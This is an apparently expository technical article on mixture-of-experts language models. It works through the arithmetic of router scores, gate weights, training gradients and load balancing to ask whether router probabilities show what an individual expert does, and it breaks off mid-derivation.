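# Router probabilities as evidence of what a single expert does in a mixture-of-experts model

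## What a router probability is, and what it is taken to show

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that runs only part of itself for any given input. The best-known examples are large transformer language models, which represent each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a vector and revise that vector layer by layer. An ordinary transformer layer contains one feed-forward network, which processes every token. An MoE layer has several such networks in parallel, called experts. A much smaller component, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores.

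Today's mixture-of-experts models save computation by running only a few experts on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion on any one token, because each layer holds 128 experts and runs 8 of them, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues, in which a gating network usually blended the outputs of all the experts. Running only the top few came later, with Shazeer and colleagues in 2017.

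Whether router probabilities justify calling an expert "the legal expert" depends first on what they measure, which takes some arithmetic to work out. The name "expert" suggests that experts divide the work by subject, and the probabilities seem to offer an easy way to see that division. In some models, one or two experts stand out in the probabilities recorded on court judgments, and it is natural to give one of them the legal label.

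### From hidden state to layer output

A token reaches the layer as its hidden state, a vector $x$. In most open models the router is a single matrix with one row $w_i$ for each expert. Its score for expert $i$ is the dot product of that row with the hidden state, plus a constant in some models:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

The more closely the hidden state lines up with an expert's row, the higher the score. A softmax then turns the scores of all $N$ experts into positive numbers that sum to 1, the router probabilities:

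$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Top-k selection keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. (Softmax preserves order, so ranking by probability gives the same set.) Many models next rescale the selected experts' probabilities so that these sum to 1 again. The results are the gate weights:

$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

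Only now do the experts run. Each selected expert maps $x$ to an output vector $E_i(x)$, and the layer adds these vectors up with the gate weights as multipliers:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The term $g_i E_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s contribution. The model adds $y$ to the residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Every layer adds its output to this sum, and the model predicts the next token from the final sum.

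Suppose a layer has four experts and three of them run for a given token. Their scores and outputs are as follows.

| Expert | Router score | Router probability | Gate weight | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 3 (about 1.10) | 0.56 | 0.6 | (1, 0) |
| B | 0 | 0.19 | 0.2 | (0, 8) |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.2 | (−3, 0) |
| D | −1 | 0.07 | none | not computed |

The exponentials of the four scores are 3, 1, 1 and about 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 5.37, gives the probabilities. Without D the total is 5, and dividing the other three exponentials by 5 gives the gate weights. The layer's output is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 8) + 0.2 × (−3, 0), which equals (0, 1.6).

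If B's score rises from 0 to ln 3 and the other scores stay the same, the selected experts' exponentials become 3, 3 and 1. A's gate weight drops from 3/5 to 3/7, about 0.43, and its router probability drops from 0.56 to 0.41. A researcher who plotted only A's probability would see a token that suits A less well, even though A's score is unchanged and the drop occurred only because B now suits the token better.

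A router probability is also relative in that it depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in the table leaves all four probabilities unchanged, so a value of 0.56 can be the same for a token that scores high on every row of the router and one that scores low on every row. The difference between two scores can be recovered from their probabilities, since $\ln(p_A / p_B) = s_A - s_B$, which is ln 3 in the original layer.

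### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The router score depends only on one expert's row and one hidden state. The router probability depends on the scores of all the experts, and the gate weight in the formula above depends on the scores of the selected ones. An expert's average share of tokens is instead a count over a whole body of text.

In the toy layer, the probability and the gate weight nearly agree (0.56 and 0.6), but only because three of the four experts run. Together, the selected experts hold 0.93 of the probability, a total that *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) calls the retained mass. In a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts, the selected eight might hold 0.4 of the probability on one token and 0.8 on another. An expert with a router probability of 0.05 on both tokens would then have a gate weight of 0.125 on the first and 0.0625 on the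 second. Whether a probability is high also depends on the number of experts, because an even spread gives each expert 0.25 in the toy layer and less than 0.01 in a layer of 128.

Most published charts of specialisation show the share of tokens routed to an expert. The standard definition comes from *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), which describes a fully open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of which run for each token. *OLMoE* defines an expert's "domain specialization" as the number of tokens from a domain that are routed to the expert, divided by the total number of tokens in that domain. Uniform routing would give each expert 8/64, or 12.5%.

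This count does not measure how much probability the router gave the expert. Suppose an expert in the toy layer has a probability of 0.4 on each of ten tokens. At 0.4 it can never rank last of four, so the layer always selects it and its share is 100%. Another expert has 0.97 on four of the tokens and 0.02 on the other six, where it ranks last and is not selected. Its share is 40%, though its average probability is also 0.4. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) distinguishes how often an expert runs, its mean weight over the tokens on which it runs, and its weight at one particular token.

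The share also measures how much of a domain's text goes to an expert, but not how much of the expert's input comes from that domain. Muennighoff and colleagues found that nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv, the repository of scientific papers, go to the first expert in OLMoE's first layer. But arXiv supplies only about 21 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training data, or roughly 0.5%. If an expert took all of those and the average 12.5% of everything else, arXiv would make up only about 4% of the tokens it processed in training. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, use a more informative comparison. They take an expert's share of the routing in one domain and subtract its average share in the other domains.

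Papers use the word "score" for different quantities. In *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), "routing scores" are the numbers after the softmax, while other papers use "score" only for the raw numbers before it, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing two papers.

### Variants

Some models apply the softmax before selecting experts and some after. Both orders give the same weights if the models that apply the softmax first then rescale the selected experts' probabilities to sum to one, because the softmax's denominator, a sum over all the experts, cancels in the rescaling. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves this.

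The order matters when a model skips the rescaling, as OLMoE does. OLMoE's gate weights are the router probabilities over all 64 experts. Without rescaling, the toy layer's weights would be 0.56, 0.19 and 0.19, and its output would shrink from (0, 1.6) to about (0, 1.49). An expert that doesn't run then still has a small effect, because its score is in the denominator. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) reports similar validation loss for the two orders in models with ordinary-sized experts, and a clear advantage for selecting first in models with many small ones. One explanation it offers is that selecting first guarantees the weights sum to 1. But with a single selected expert, selecting first makes the gate weight 1 whatever the score, and *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) points out that the router then gets no training signal through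 that weight.

Researchers do not always track this difference. Yoon and colleagues give the rescaled formula for all four models they study, while Engmann and colleagues give the unrescaled one for all of theirs, even though both sets include OLMoE. The choice of formula does not affect the ranking of experts at a single token, but it can change averages over many tokens because the divisor varies from token to token.

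Some models don't use a softmax. DeepSeek-V3 instead passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts' scores, and then rescales the selected experts' values to sum to 1. The toy scores become 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.27, and the gate weights 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. Raising B's score to ln 3 would leave A's 0.75 unchanged, but the rescaling would still reduce A's gate weight to 0.375. DeepSeek-V3 also adds a bias to each expert's score to balance the load across experts. This bias affects which experts run but not their gate weights, as *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes. An expert can therefore be selected over another whose score before the bias is higher.

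According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the successor model replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus, a smooth function with no upper limit, and uses a fixed hash of the token's ID to pick the experts in its first several layers. The choice of expert in those layers isn't learned, so it isn't evidence of the expert's subject.

Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token and add their output to that of the routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, 6 of which run for each token. A chart of routing shares leaves out the shared experts. In experimental routers that use a sparse alternative to the softmax, a selected expert can have a probability of exactly zero, in which case selecting it does not affect the output. The toy layer uses a softmax, rescales over the selected experts, and has no shared expert or bias.

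### What it means for an expert to "do" something

People use the phrase "what this expert does" in at least three senses, and the label "legal expert" slides easily between them.

"What an expert does" can mean which tokens it receives. A researcher can determine this from routing data without further assumptions, provided they count the right thing.

What an expert does can also mean the vector it outputs, which router probabilities don't measure. In the toy layer, A's output is (1, 0), and this can't be inferred from the router's scores. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) measures an expert's input and output separately, using "routing specialization" for the tokens it receives and "functional specialization" for the words whose scores its output raises. For example, an expert in the fifteenth layer of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B responds to conjunctions, and on the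 "and" of "boots and the like" its output promotes the words "alike" and "like". Someone with only the routing data would call this an expert on "and", while someone with only the output would say it completes a stock phrase. Both descriptions would be right, but neither could be worked out from the other.

Finally, it can mean how the model's prediction depends on the expert. To find out, a researcher has to intervene. Engmann and colleagues use ablation: they set one expert's output to zero at one token and measure how much the model's loss on the next token rises,

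$$\Delta L_i = L^{(-i)} - L$$

where $L$ is the negative log of the probability that the intact model gives to the actual next token, and $L^{(-i)}$ is the same quantity with expert $i$ silenced. Alongside it they record how far the ablation moves the layer's output vector. The two can part company, since later layers may ignore or correct a large movement.

### The inference in four premises

Getting from "the router gives this expert a high probability on legal text" to "this expert handles legal text for the model" takes four premises.

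1. The probability follows content. It rises because the text is legal, and not because legal texts happen to be full of certain words, or because of where a token stands in the sequence.
2. The content is one describable thing. If the same expert also runs on chess notation and Portuguese verb endings, "legal" names only a part of what it receives.
3. A high probability means a large contribution. The gate weight only multiplies the expert's output, and an output close to zero stays close to zero under any multiplier.
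4. The model's output depends on that contribution. If the other experts, or later layers, would have led to the same prediction anyway, the expert took part without being needed.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the tokens that an expert receives. Premise 3 extends the claim to the vector the expert writes, and premise 4 extends it to the model's prediction. Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, an expert could receive only legal text but contribute almost nothing to processing it. An expert could also be as important for several unrelated things as it is for legal text.

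Few authors defend all four premises. More often, they state an observation that falls under premise 1 in words that assume the other three. Muennighoff and colleagues take the strongly uneven routing of arXiv and other distinctive domains in OLMoE as a sign that the experts' knowledge has little redundancy. Routing counts alone cannot establish that, because two experts could receive different tokens and still compute much the same function. They also write that an expert with a share of 0% in a domain can be removed without any loss of performance there. This claim is much safer, since an expert that never runs adds nothing. However, OLMoE does not rescale its gate weights, so deleting the expert's row from the router along with the expert would slightly raise the gate weights of the others, just as deleting D from the unrescaled toy layer raises A from 0.56 to 0.6.

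Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that the technical reports on DeepSeek-V3 and dots.llm1, like OLMoE's, discuss specialisation by comparing which experts run on different kinds of text. They name Mixtral, whose experts show little specialisation, as the exception. They add that the purpose of these comparisons is mostly practical. A team training a model wants to know whether its experts are all becoming copies of one another, which it can check without knowing what any one of them is for.

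Interpretability researchers do need to know what an expert does. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, illustrate the intuition with an expert that processes medical text and contributes medical knowledge and reasoning when the input concerns healthcare. "Processes" is a claim about routing and "contributes" is a claim about output, and the claim about output makes the label interesting. They themselves doubt premise 2, and argue that an expert typically serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. Herbst and colleagues dispute premise 3. In their view, selection only gives an expert the opportunity to act, so they label each expert from texts chosen by the size of its contribution.

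The people with most at stake are probably those who prune models, that is, who delete whole experts to save memory. A pruner needs no label for an expert and can do without premise 2, but has to care a great deal about premise 4. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, recount how earlier methods ranked experts by router weights, by how often each expert ran, or by gate values. Their own criterion multiplies the gate value by the length of the expert's output vector and averages over the tokens on which the expert runs:

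$$R_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|} \sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x) \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

where $X_i$ is the set of those tokens. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applies the same formula to multilingual production tasks. The extra factor amounts to measuring premise 3 instead of assuming it. It leaves premise 4 as an assumption, and Engmann and colleagues turn that assumption into something testable: among the experts that run at a token, those that rank higher on the pruner's statistic should cause a larger rise in loss when ablated.

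Some uses require much less. Wang and colleagues mention security research in which an eavesdropper recovers information about a user's query by observing which experts run. This attack only requires routing to depend on the input in a regular way. It would work even if the experts' outputs were zero, as long as the routing stayed the same.

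## What training makes the router score measure

A mixture-of-experts model learns its routing without topic labels. Two things change the router's weights during training: the language-modelling loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted the next token, and load balancing, which is any method of spreading tokens evenly over the experts. According to premise 1, an expert's router probability rises because a text is legal. If so, one of these two must have trained the router to do this, and both have formulas exact enough to check.

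### The gradient on a selected expert's score

Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A router score affects the loss only through the gate weights, so the derivation is short. Write $L$ for the loss at one token and $G = \partial L / \partial y$ for its gradient with respect to the layer's output $y$. Raising expert $j$'s score raises its own gate weight and lowers the others, because the gate weights sum to 1:

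$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial s_j} = g_j (1 - g_j), \qquad \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = -g_i \, g_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

Multiplying each of these by the matching expert's output and adding them up gives the effect on the layer's output:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = g_j \left( E_j(x) - y \right)$$

So a higher score moves the layer's output towards that expert's output and away from the current mixture. The chain rule then gives the gradient on the score:

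$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = g_j \; G \cdot \left( E_j(x) - y \right)$$

Yoon and colleagues derive this formula for language models. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same formula for models that process images as well as text.

The toy layer from the previous section produced the output (0, 1.6). Suppose $G$ is (−1, 0), so the loss falls as the first coordinate of the output rises.

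| Expert | Gate weight | Expert output minus layer output | Dot product with $G$ | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (1, −1.6) | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | (0, 6.4) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | (−3, −1.6) | 3 | +0.6 |

A training step moves each score against its gradient, so A's score rises, C's falls and B's stays put. (As a check, raising A's score by 0.1 and recomputing the layer moves the first coordinate from 0 to 0.059, close to the predicted 0.06.)

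B has by far the longest output vector, but its score doesn't change, because the loss at this token doesn't depend on the second coordinate. If the text had continued with a different word, $G$ might have been (0, −1). The three gradients would then be 0.96, −1.28 and 0.32, and only B's score would rise. The hidden state is the same in both cases, and the router computes its scores before the next word is known, so at best it can learn an average over the words that tend to follow such a hidden state.

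The comparison with the other experts matters just as much. Suppose the layer runs only B and C, with gate weights of 0.5 each. Its output is (−1.5, 4), and with $G$ back at (−1, 0), the gradients are −0.75 for B and +0.75 for C. B's output does nothing to lower the loss at this token, but B's score still rises because C's output is worse.

The language-modelling loss trains the router to score each expert by how useful it is compared with the other experts running on the same token. A topic can affect the score only if it predicts that relative usefulness.

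The score is the dot product of the expert's row with the hidden state $x$, so the gradient on the row is the gradient on the score times $x$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the training step above adds $0.6\,\eta\,x$ to A's row. On a later token with hidden state $x'$, that step alone raises A's score by $0.6\,\eta\,(x \cdot x')$. After many steps, the row is its starting value plus a weighted sum of hidden states, with positive weights where the expert did better than the mixture and negative weights where it did worse. This is exact only for plain gradient descent, and real optimisers are more elaborate. A high score then means roughly that the new hidden state resembles those on which the expert did better than the mixture. If legal tokens have similar hidden states and one expert was better on them, that expert will often score high on legal text.

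The experts learn at the same time as the router. The gradient on a selected expert's output vector is $g_j G$, so an expert improves on the tokens it receives, and faster where its gate weight $g_j$ is high. An expert that is slightly better on legal tokens early in training receives more of them, which trains it further on them and raises its router score for them. This feedback loop is probably the best reason to expect premise 1 to hold at least in part. But the loop would work equally well with any other regularity in the hidden states that separated tokens early in training, including ones that no human reader would call a topic.

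Hua and colleagues see this dependence on the task loss as a defect. They want routing to reflect the structure of the input, so they replace the usual router with a model that sorts hidden states into clusters, and train it separately from the task. They would not need this design if ordinary training already made router scores describe the input.

### Experts that do not run

D did not run in the toy layer, and the gradient on its score is zero. Without D's output, training cannot show whether D would have done better than C. Training compares the selected experts with one another but never compares that set with a different one. Yoon and colleagues call this a "counterfactual blind spot", and their experiments with substitute experts suggest that it does real harm on hard tokens.

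The gradient on D's score is exactly zero only when the model rescales its gate weights over the selected experts. In a model like OLMoE, which skips the rescaling, D's score stays in the softmax's denominator and gets the gradient $-p_D \, G \cdot y$. With $G$ at (0, −1), this is about 0.10 in the toy layer, compared with −1.21 for B. Hua and colleagues give this gradient as zero, although their softmax also runs over all the experts. This small term depends on D's probability and the whole layer's output, but not on what D would have computed.

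A low router probability can therefore mean either that the expert ran on similar tokens and did worse than the experts that ran with it, or that it rarely ran on such tokens. Because the probability doesn't distinguish between these cases, an expert's low probability on medical text, for example, is weak evidence that it would be bad at medicine. A high probability is more informative, though it reflects a comparison only with the experts that ran on the same tokens.

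Early chance differences between experts may also last. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier findings that routing settles early in training and changes little afterwards, and they argue that the blind spot explains this. The gate weight at the front of the formula also helps these differences last. In the toy layer, A's score gets a push of 0.6 for an advantage of 1, while C's output has to be worse by 3 for its score to get a push of the same size. Hua and colleagues describe the result as a loop in which experts that are ahead receive more tokens and stronger updates, and the rest fall further behind.

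### The balancing loss

Without balancing, this loop can make the load very uneven. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained small models on the OLMoE design, with and without balancing, and switched the training data to pure code halfway through. In one 64-expert model without balancing, which had seen seven kinds of text before the switch, the busiest expert in a layer ended up with about 89% of the tokens on average, compared with 12.5% under an even spread. Nearly a quarter of the experts received less than 1% of an even share.

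The unbalanced model predicted text about as well as the balanced ones, so this run doesn't show that collapse hurts prediction in a model of this size. But collapse can leave most of the experts' capacity unused, as it did here, and an overloaded expert also slows computation when the experts are on different chips.

The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss. In the widely used version from the Switch Transformer (Fedus and colleagues, 2022), the term is

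$$L_{\text{bal}} = \lambda N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, \bar{p}_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a coefficient, $N$ is the number of experts, $\bar{p}_i$ is expert $i$'s mean router probability over a batch of tokens, and $f_i$ is its share of the routing slots in that batch. (A layer that runs two experts per token fills two slots per token.)

For example, a layer might run two of four experts, with A, B, C and D filling 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the slots and having mean probabilities equal to those shares. Multiplying each expert's share by its mean probability and adding the products gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Multiplying that sum by the number of experts and the coefficient gives 1.2 times the coefficient, compared with 1 times the coefficient for an even spread.

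The shares $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no useful gradient, and training treats them as constants. In a batch of $T$ tokens, the gradient on expert $i$'s score at token $t$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_{ti}} = \frac{\lambda N}{T} \; p_{ti} \left( f_i - \sum_{j} p_{tj} f_j \right)$$

The table below leaves out the constant $\lambda N / T$ and gives the rest for two tokens in this batch. The second token has the first one's router probabilities in reverse order.

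| Expert | Share of slots | Probability, token 1 | Gradient, token 1 | Probability, token 2 | Gradient, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.04 | 0.1 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.4 | −0.04 |

On both tokens, the balancing loss lowers A's score and raises D's, even though A has only a 10% probability on the second token. It does the same for every token in the batch, because the busiest expert's share is always above a weighted average of all the shares and the least busy expert's share is always below it. A token affects the size of these changes only through its own router probabilities, since the formula doesn't include the experts' outputs or the next word. The balancing loss therefore treats a token from a court judgment and a token from a recipe identically if they have the same router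 probabilities.

A trained score is thus a compromise. Hou and Yurtsever point out that the scores stop changing when the two gradients cancel, and that a larger coefficient reduces the remaining imbalance without eliminating it. An expert that handles something common in the training data gets lower scores than its usefulness alone would give it, and an expert that handles something rare gets higher ones. The probability the router assigns to a "legal expert" therefore depends on both the sentence and the amount of legal text in the training data.

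Hua and colleagues go further, arguing that the balancing loss evens the load by penalising high probabilities, which leaves many tokens near the boundary between two experts and makes the router indecisive. The formula supports this only for experts that receive more than the average share of tokens. When all the shares are equal, the gradient is zero however sharply the probabilities peak, so a balanced router can in principle still be decisive. Whether training produces such a router depends heavily on how much text the balancing covers.

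### Balancing with a bias

The selection-only bias in DeepSeek-V3 comes from a 2024 proposal by Lean Wang and colleagues for balancing without an extra loss. After every training step, each expert's bias $b_i$ moves by a fixed amount $\eta$, up if the expert received too few tokens and down if it received too many:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta \, \text{sign}(\text{fair share} - \text{load}_i)$$

Hou and Yurtsever set $\eta$ to 0.001 in their experiments, so an expert that gets less than its fair share for 40 steps in a row gains 0.04.

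Their models add the bias to the router probability. In the toy layer, the probabilities for experts A to D are 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.07. If C has received many tokens and has a bias of −0.05, while D has received few and has a bias of +0.10, the selection scores are 0.56, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.17, so the layer runs A, B and D. The gate weights still come from the unbiased probabilities. If the layer rescales these to sum to 1, the weights are 0.69 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.08 for D.

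Selection no longer follows gate weight. A chart of routing shares would count D as much as A and would not count C, even though the router scores C higher than D. The probabilities before the bias is added show what the router learned about this token, but determining which experts processed it requires including the bias.

The biases are large enough for this to matter. Hou and Yurtsever test their own variant, in which the bias moves in proportion to the imbalance. In a 64-expert model, the root-mean-square bias was 0.04, about two and a half times the average router probability of 0.016 (1/64).

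Because the bias stays out of the loss, only the language-modelling gradient trains the router's rows, so the scores should reflect experts' relative usefulness more cleanly than those of a model with a balancing loss. Balancing still affects the scores indirectly, because the bias helps decide which experts run, and only experts that run receive a proper gradient. This has the advantage of trying idle experts on tokens they would otherwise never receive. But Yoon and colleagues note that the bias follows total load and carries no information about which alternative expert would have predicted a particular token better.

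### What the tokens in a batch have in common

Balancing also affects which features of the hidden state a router can use. Wang and colleagues (a different group from Lean Wang's) prove a result about this for a simplified case. They write each hidden state as the sum of a vector $\mu$ that all tokens share and a remainder $\xi_i$ that differs from token to token and averages out to zero. Their simplified balancing loss is the squared distance between the average router probabilities and a perfectly even spread. They also assume that all the scores are small, so that the softmax is close to a linear function. Under these assumptions, a router that nearly minimises the loss must give the shared vector almost the same score for every expert:

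$$w_i \cdot \mu \approx w_j \cdot \mu \quad \text{for all experts } i, j$$

The softmax ignores any amount that all the scores have in common, so the shared vector then has no effect on routing.

An example with two experts, A and B, shows why. Let the shared vector be (10, 0) and take two tokens with hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1). If A's router row is (0.02, 0.05) and B's is (0, −0.05), A scores 0.25 and 0.15 on the two tokens while B scores −0.05 and 0.05, so A gets both tokens. Most of A's lead comes from the coordinate that the tokens share. If the first entry of both rows is 0.01 instead, A scores 0.15 and 0.05 while B scores 0.05 and 0.15, so each expert gets one token, and only the second coordinate determines which.

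The proposition assumes a simpler setting than real training, where balancing losses use counts of routed tokens, scores are not always small, and the language-modelling loss acts on the same weights. An all-zero router would also satisfy the condition, so the result describes what balancing removes but not what the router uses instead. Wang and colleagues expect real routers to weaken the shared direction without eliminating it.

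Their measurements fit that expectation in some models. They ran 16 sequences of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, and found that the hidden states within a sequence grow more alike in deeper layers. From about the eleventh layer on, the router's scores don't also grow more alike, because the router responds less to the direction the hidden states share. The router in Trinity-Mini, which uses balancing without an extra loss, doesn't suppress the shared direction in this way.

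The balancing loss may explain the difference, but so may the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Trinity-Mini was trained with Muon and gpt-oss-20b with the more common AdamW. Trinity-Mini's hidden states don't grow more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture, but again the model without a balancing loss was trained with Muon. The optimiser alone could plausibly matter, since in two models of identical design they found hidden states with lengths of 25 to 35 under AdamW and 12 to 14 under Muon. Separating the two explanations would require two models that differ only in their balancing method.

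If the proposition is roughly right, what the tokens in a batch share matters for premise 1. In a batch of mixed text, "legal" helps distinguish tokens from one another, and the router can use it. When the batch contains only court judgments, "legal" is part of the shared vector, and balancing trains the router not to use it.

### Narrow batches

The balancing loss leads to the same conclusion without any approximation. For example, a batch might contain equal amounts of ten kinds of text, with each token sent to one of ten experts. The router gives the matching expert a probability of 0.91 and every other expert 0.01. Across the batch, each expert receives a 0.1 share of the tokens and has a mean probability of 0.1, so the loss is at its balanced value of 1 (times the coefficient) and its gradient is zero.

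If the loss is computed over a single court judgment, the legal expert's share is 1 and its mean probability is 0.91, so the loss rises to 9.1. The gradient on its score is positive on every token (0.082 before the constant), so training lowers the legal expert's score on the very text it specialises in. The router and the text are the same as before, and only the set of tokens used for the averages has changed.

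Such narrow averages are common. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (*MoE Routing Testbed*, 2026) write that many public training frameworks balance by default over the tokens on one device, which in large training runs may be a single sequence. They credit the observation to Qiu and colleagues (*Demons in the Detail*, 2025), who addressed this problem. According to Wang and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that models balanced over such small groups lost any specialisation and used the same experts for inputs on different topics. Wang and colleagues offer their proposition as a possible explanation, because the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which would keep the router from settling on the directions that carry information.

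Hou and Yurtsever measured how much of the link between domain and expert remains under different kinds of balancing. They further trained copies of a released OLMoE model, some on a general mixture of six kinds of text and others on code alone. They then ran held-out text from those six domains and from code through each copy and recorded which experts the layers selected.

The measure is the mutual information between a token's domain and an expert selected for it. It is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and it reaches ln 7, about 1.95, if the expert's identity always reveals the domain. The starting model scored 0.141. Randomly shuffling the domain labels reduced this to 0.0007, so chance does not explain the link between domain and expert.

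| Balancing during further training | After the general mixture | After code alone | After code alone, bias set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.137 | no bias |
| Balancing loss, coefficient 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.110 | no bias |
| Bias, fixed steps | 0.145 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| Bias, steps proportional to imbalance | 0.145 | 0.074 | 0.111 |

Balancing with a bias removed almost none of the information on the general mixture, but about half of it on code alone. The loss on code is expected, because the balancer has to spread a single kind of text over all the experts. Setting the bias to zero restored more than half of the lost information, so that part of the loss came from the selection step and not from the router's weights.

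Hou and Yurtsever conclude that bias-based balancing reduces specialisation less than a balancing loss does. On code, this is true only if the comparison takes the evenness of the load into account. At the usual coefficient of 0.01, the loss preserved more information than the bias (0.110 against 0.074) but left the load far less even. When they raised the coefficient to 0.4, the load was still less even than with a bias, and less information remained. So the bias gives a better trade-off between specialisation and even load, but a model that uses it does not necessarily have more specialised routing than one with a weak balancing loss.

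The same experiment provides some evidence that scores track usefulness, as the gradient implies. In the models trained with the fixed-step bias on code alone, setting the bias to zero lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.19 to 2.17 on code and from 7.36 to 7.17 on the general mixture. The models therefore predicted text slightly better using the experts with the highest unbiased scores than using the experts chosen with the bias.

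For premise 1, the size of the starting value may matter more than the differences between methods. The mutual information of 0.141 is about 7% of the maximum, which means that learning which expert a layer in this model selected for a token removes, on average, only about 7% of the uncertainty about which of the seven domains the token came from. The full pattern of selected experts across all the layers could reveal much more, and some individual experts are much more strongly associated with one domain, such as the OLMoE expert that receives nearly all tokens from scientific papers.

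### Wide batches

Balancing can still coexist with specialisation. Without balancing, the router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, leaving no division of labour to describe. The ten-expert example also shows that perfectly specialised routing can fully satisfy a balancing loss, provided the batch is wide enough and the kinds of text are about equally common.

Falke and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting with a known right answer. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, mostly in different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had a single MoE layer with 32 experts and used four per token, so four experts could in principle serve each language.

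They tracked routing purity and expert utilisation. Routing purity is the largest fraction of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts. Expert utilisation measures how evenly the experts share the load. They tested 98 configurations, varying the balancing method, its strength, and the number of sequences over which they balanced, from one to 64.

When the models were balanced over one sequence at a time, purity fell almost linearly as evenness rose. When they were balanced over more sequences, this tradeoff weakened, and the models could have a good deal of both. The choice of method made little difference by comparison. A balancing loss, a bias and two algorithms that assign tokens to experts directly all worked well when the batch included enough sequences. This suggests that anyone comparing the routing of two models should find out how many sequences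 each was balanced over, as well as whether it used a loss or a bias.

Wide batches didn't help in every setup. Some training systems cap the number of tokens an expert may process and drop the excess. Under strict caps, the models in the testbed could not specialise as far. Strong balancing over small groups then gave the lowest prediction loss, because it was the only way to avoid dropping tokens.

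To test the result at a larger scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary data, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in all of them, where 1 is perfectly even. The models with wider balancing predicted text better, with the largest gains on scientific papers and mathematics, where specialised experts would be most useful. This is indirect evidence of specialisation, because measuring purity requires known domains, which this data lacked.

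Languages with different scripts are about as easy to tell apart as any kinds of natural text, often from a single token. The testbed shows that router scores can follow content when the content is this distinct and the batch is wide. It doesn't show that they would separate contracts from court judgments, or law from politics.

Even here, language was not the best guide for every token. Falke and colleagues built a reference router that forced tokens to the experts for their language, and varied the share of tokens it applied to. Forcing all the tokens gave the worst predictions, worse than letting the learned router choose every route. Predictions were best when they forced roughly half the tokens, those whose language a classifier could identify most confidently, and let the learned router choose for the rest. The rest included digits, punctuation marks and names, which appear in every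 language.

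## How position, word identity and context enter the routing decision

The router's only input is the hidden state, so a token's position, the word itself and the surrounding text can affect the scores only by changing the hidden state. A court judgment differs from a recipe in all three, so it is hard to confirm from routing data alone premise 1, that the probability follows content.

### Similar hidden states, similar scores

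Wang and colleagues put a limit on how far apart the scores of two similar tokens can be. Let $W$ be the router's matrix, with one row for each expert, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the hidden states of two tokens. The difference between their scores is $W(x - x')$. A matrix can lengthen a vector only by some maximum factor, written $\lVert W \rVert$, so

$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

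Their Proposition 1 sharpens this bound. Hidden states do not spread evenly over all the available directions, so let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that account for most of their length. Splitting $x - x'$ into the part inside those directions and the part outside, and applying the triangle inequality, gives

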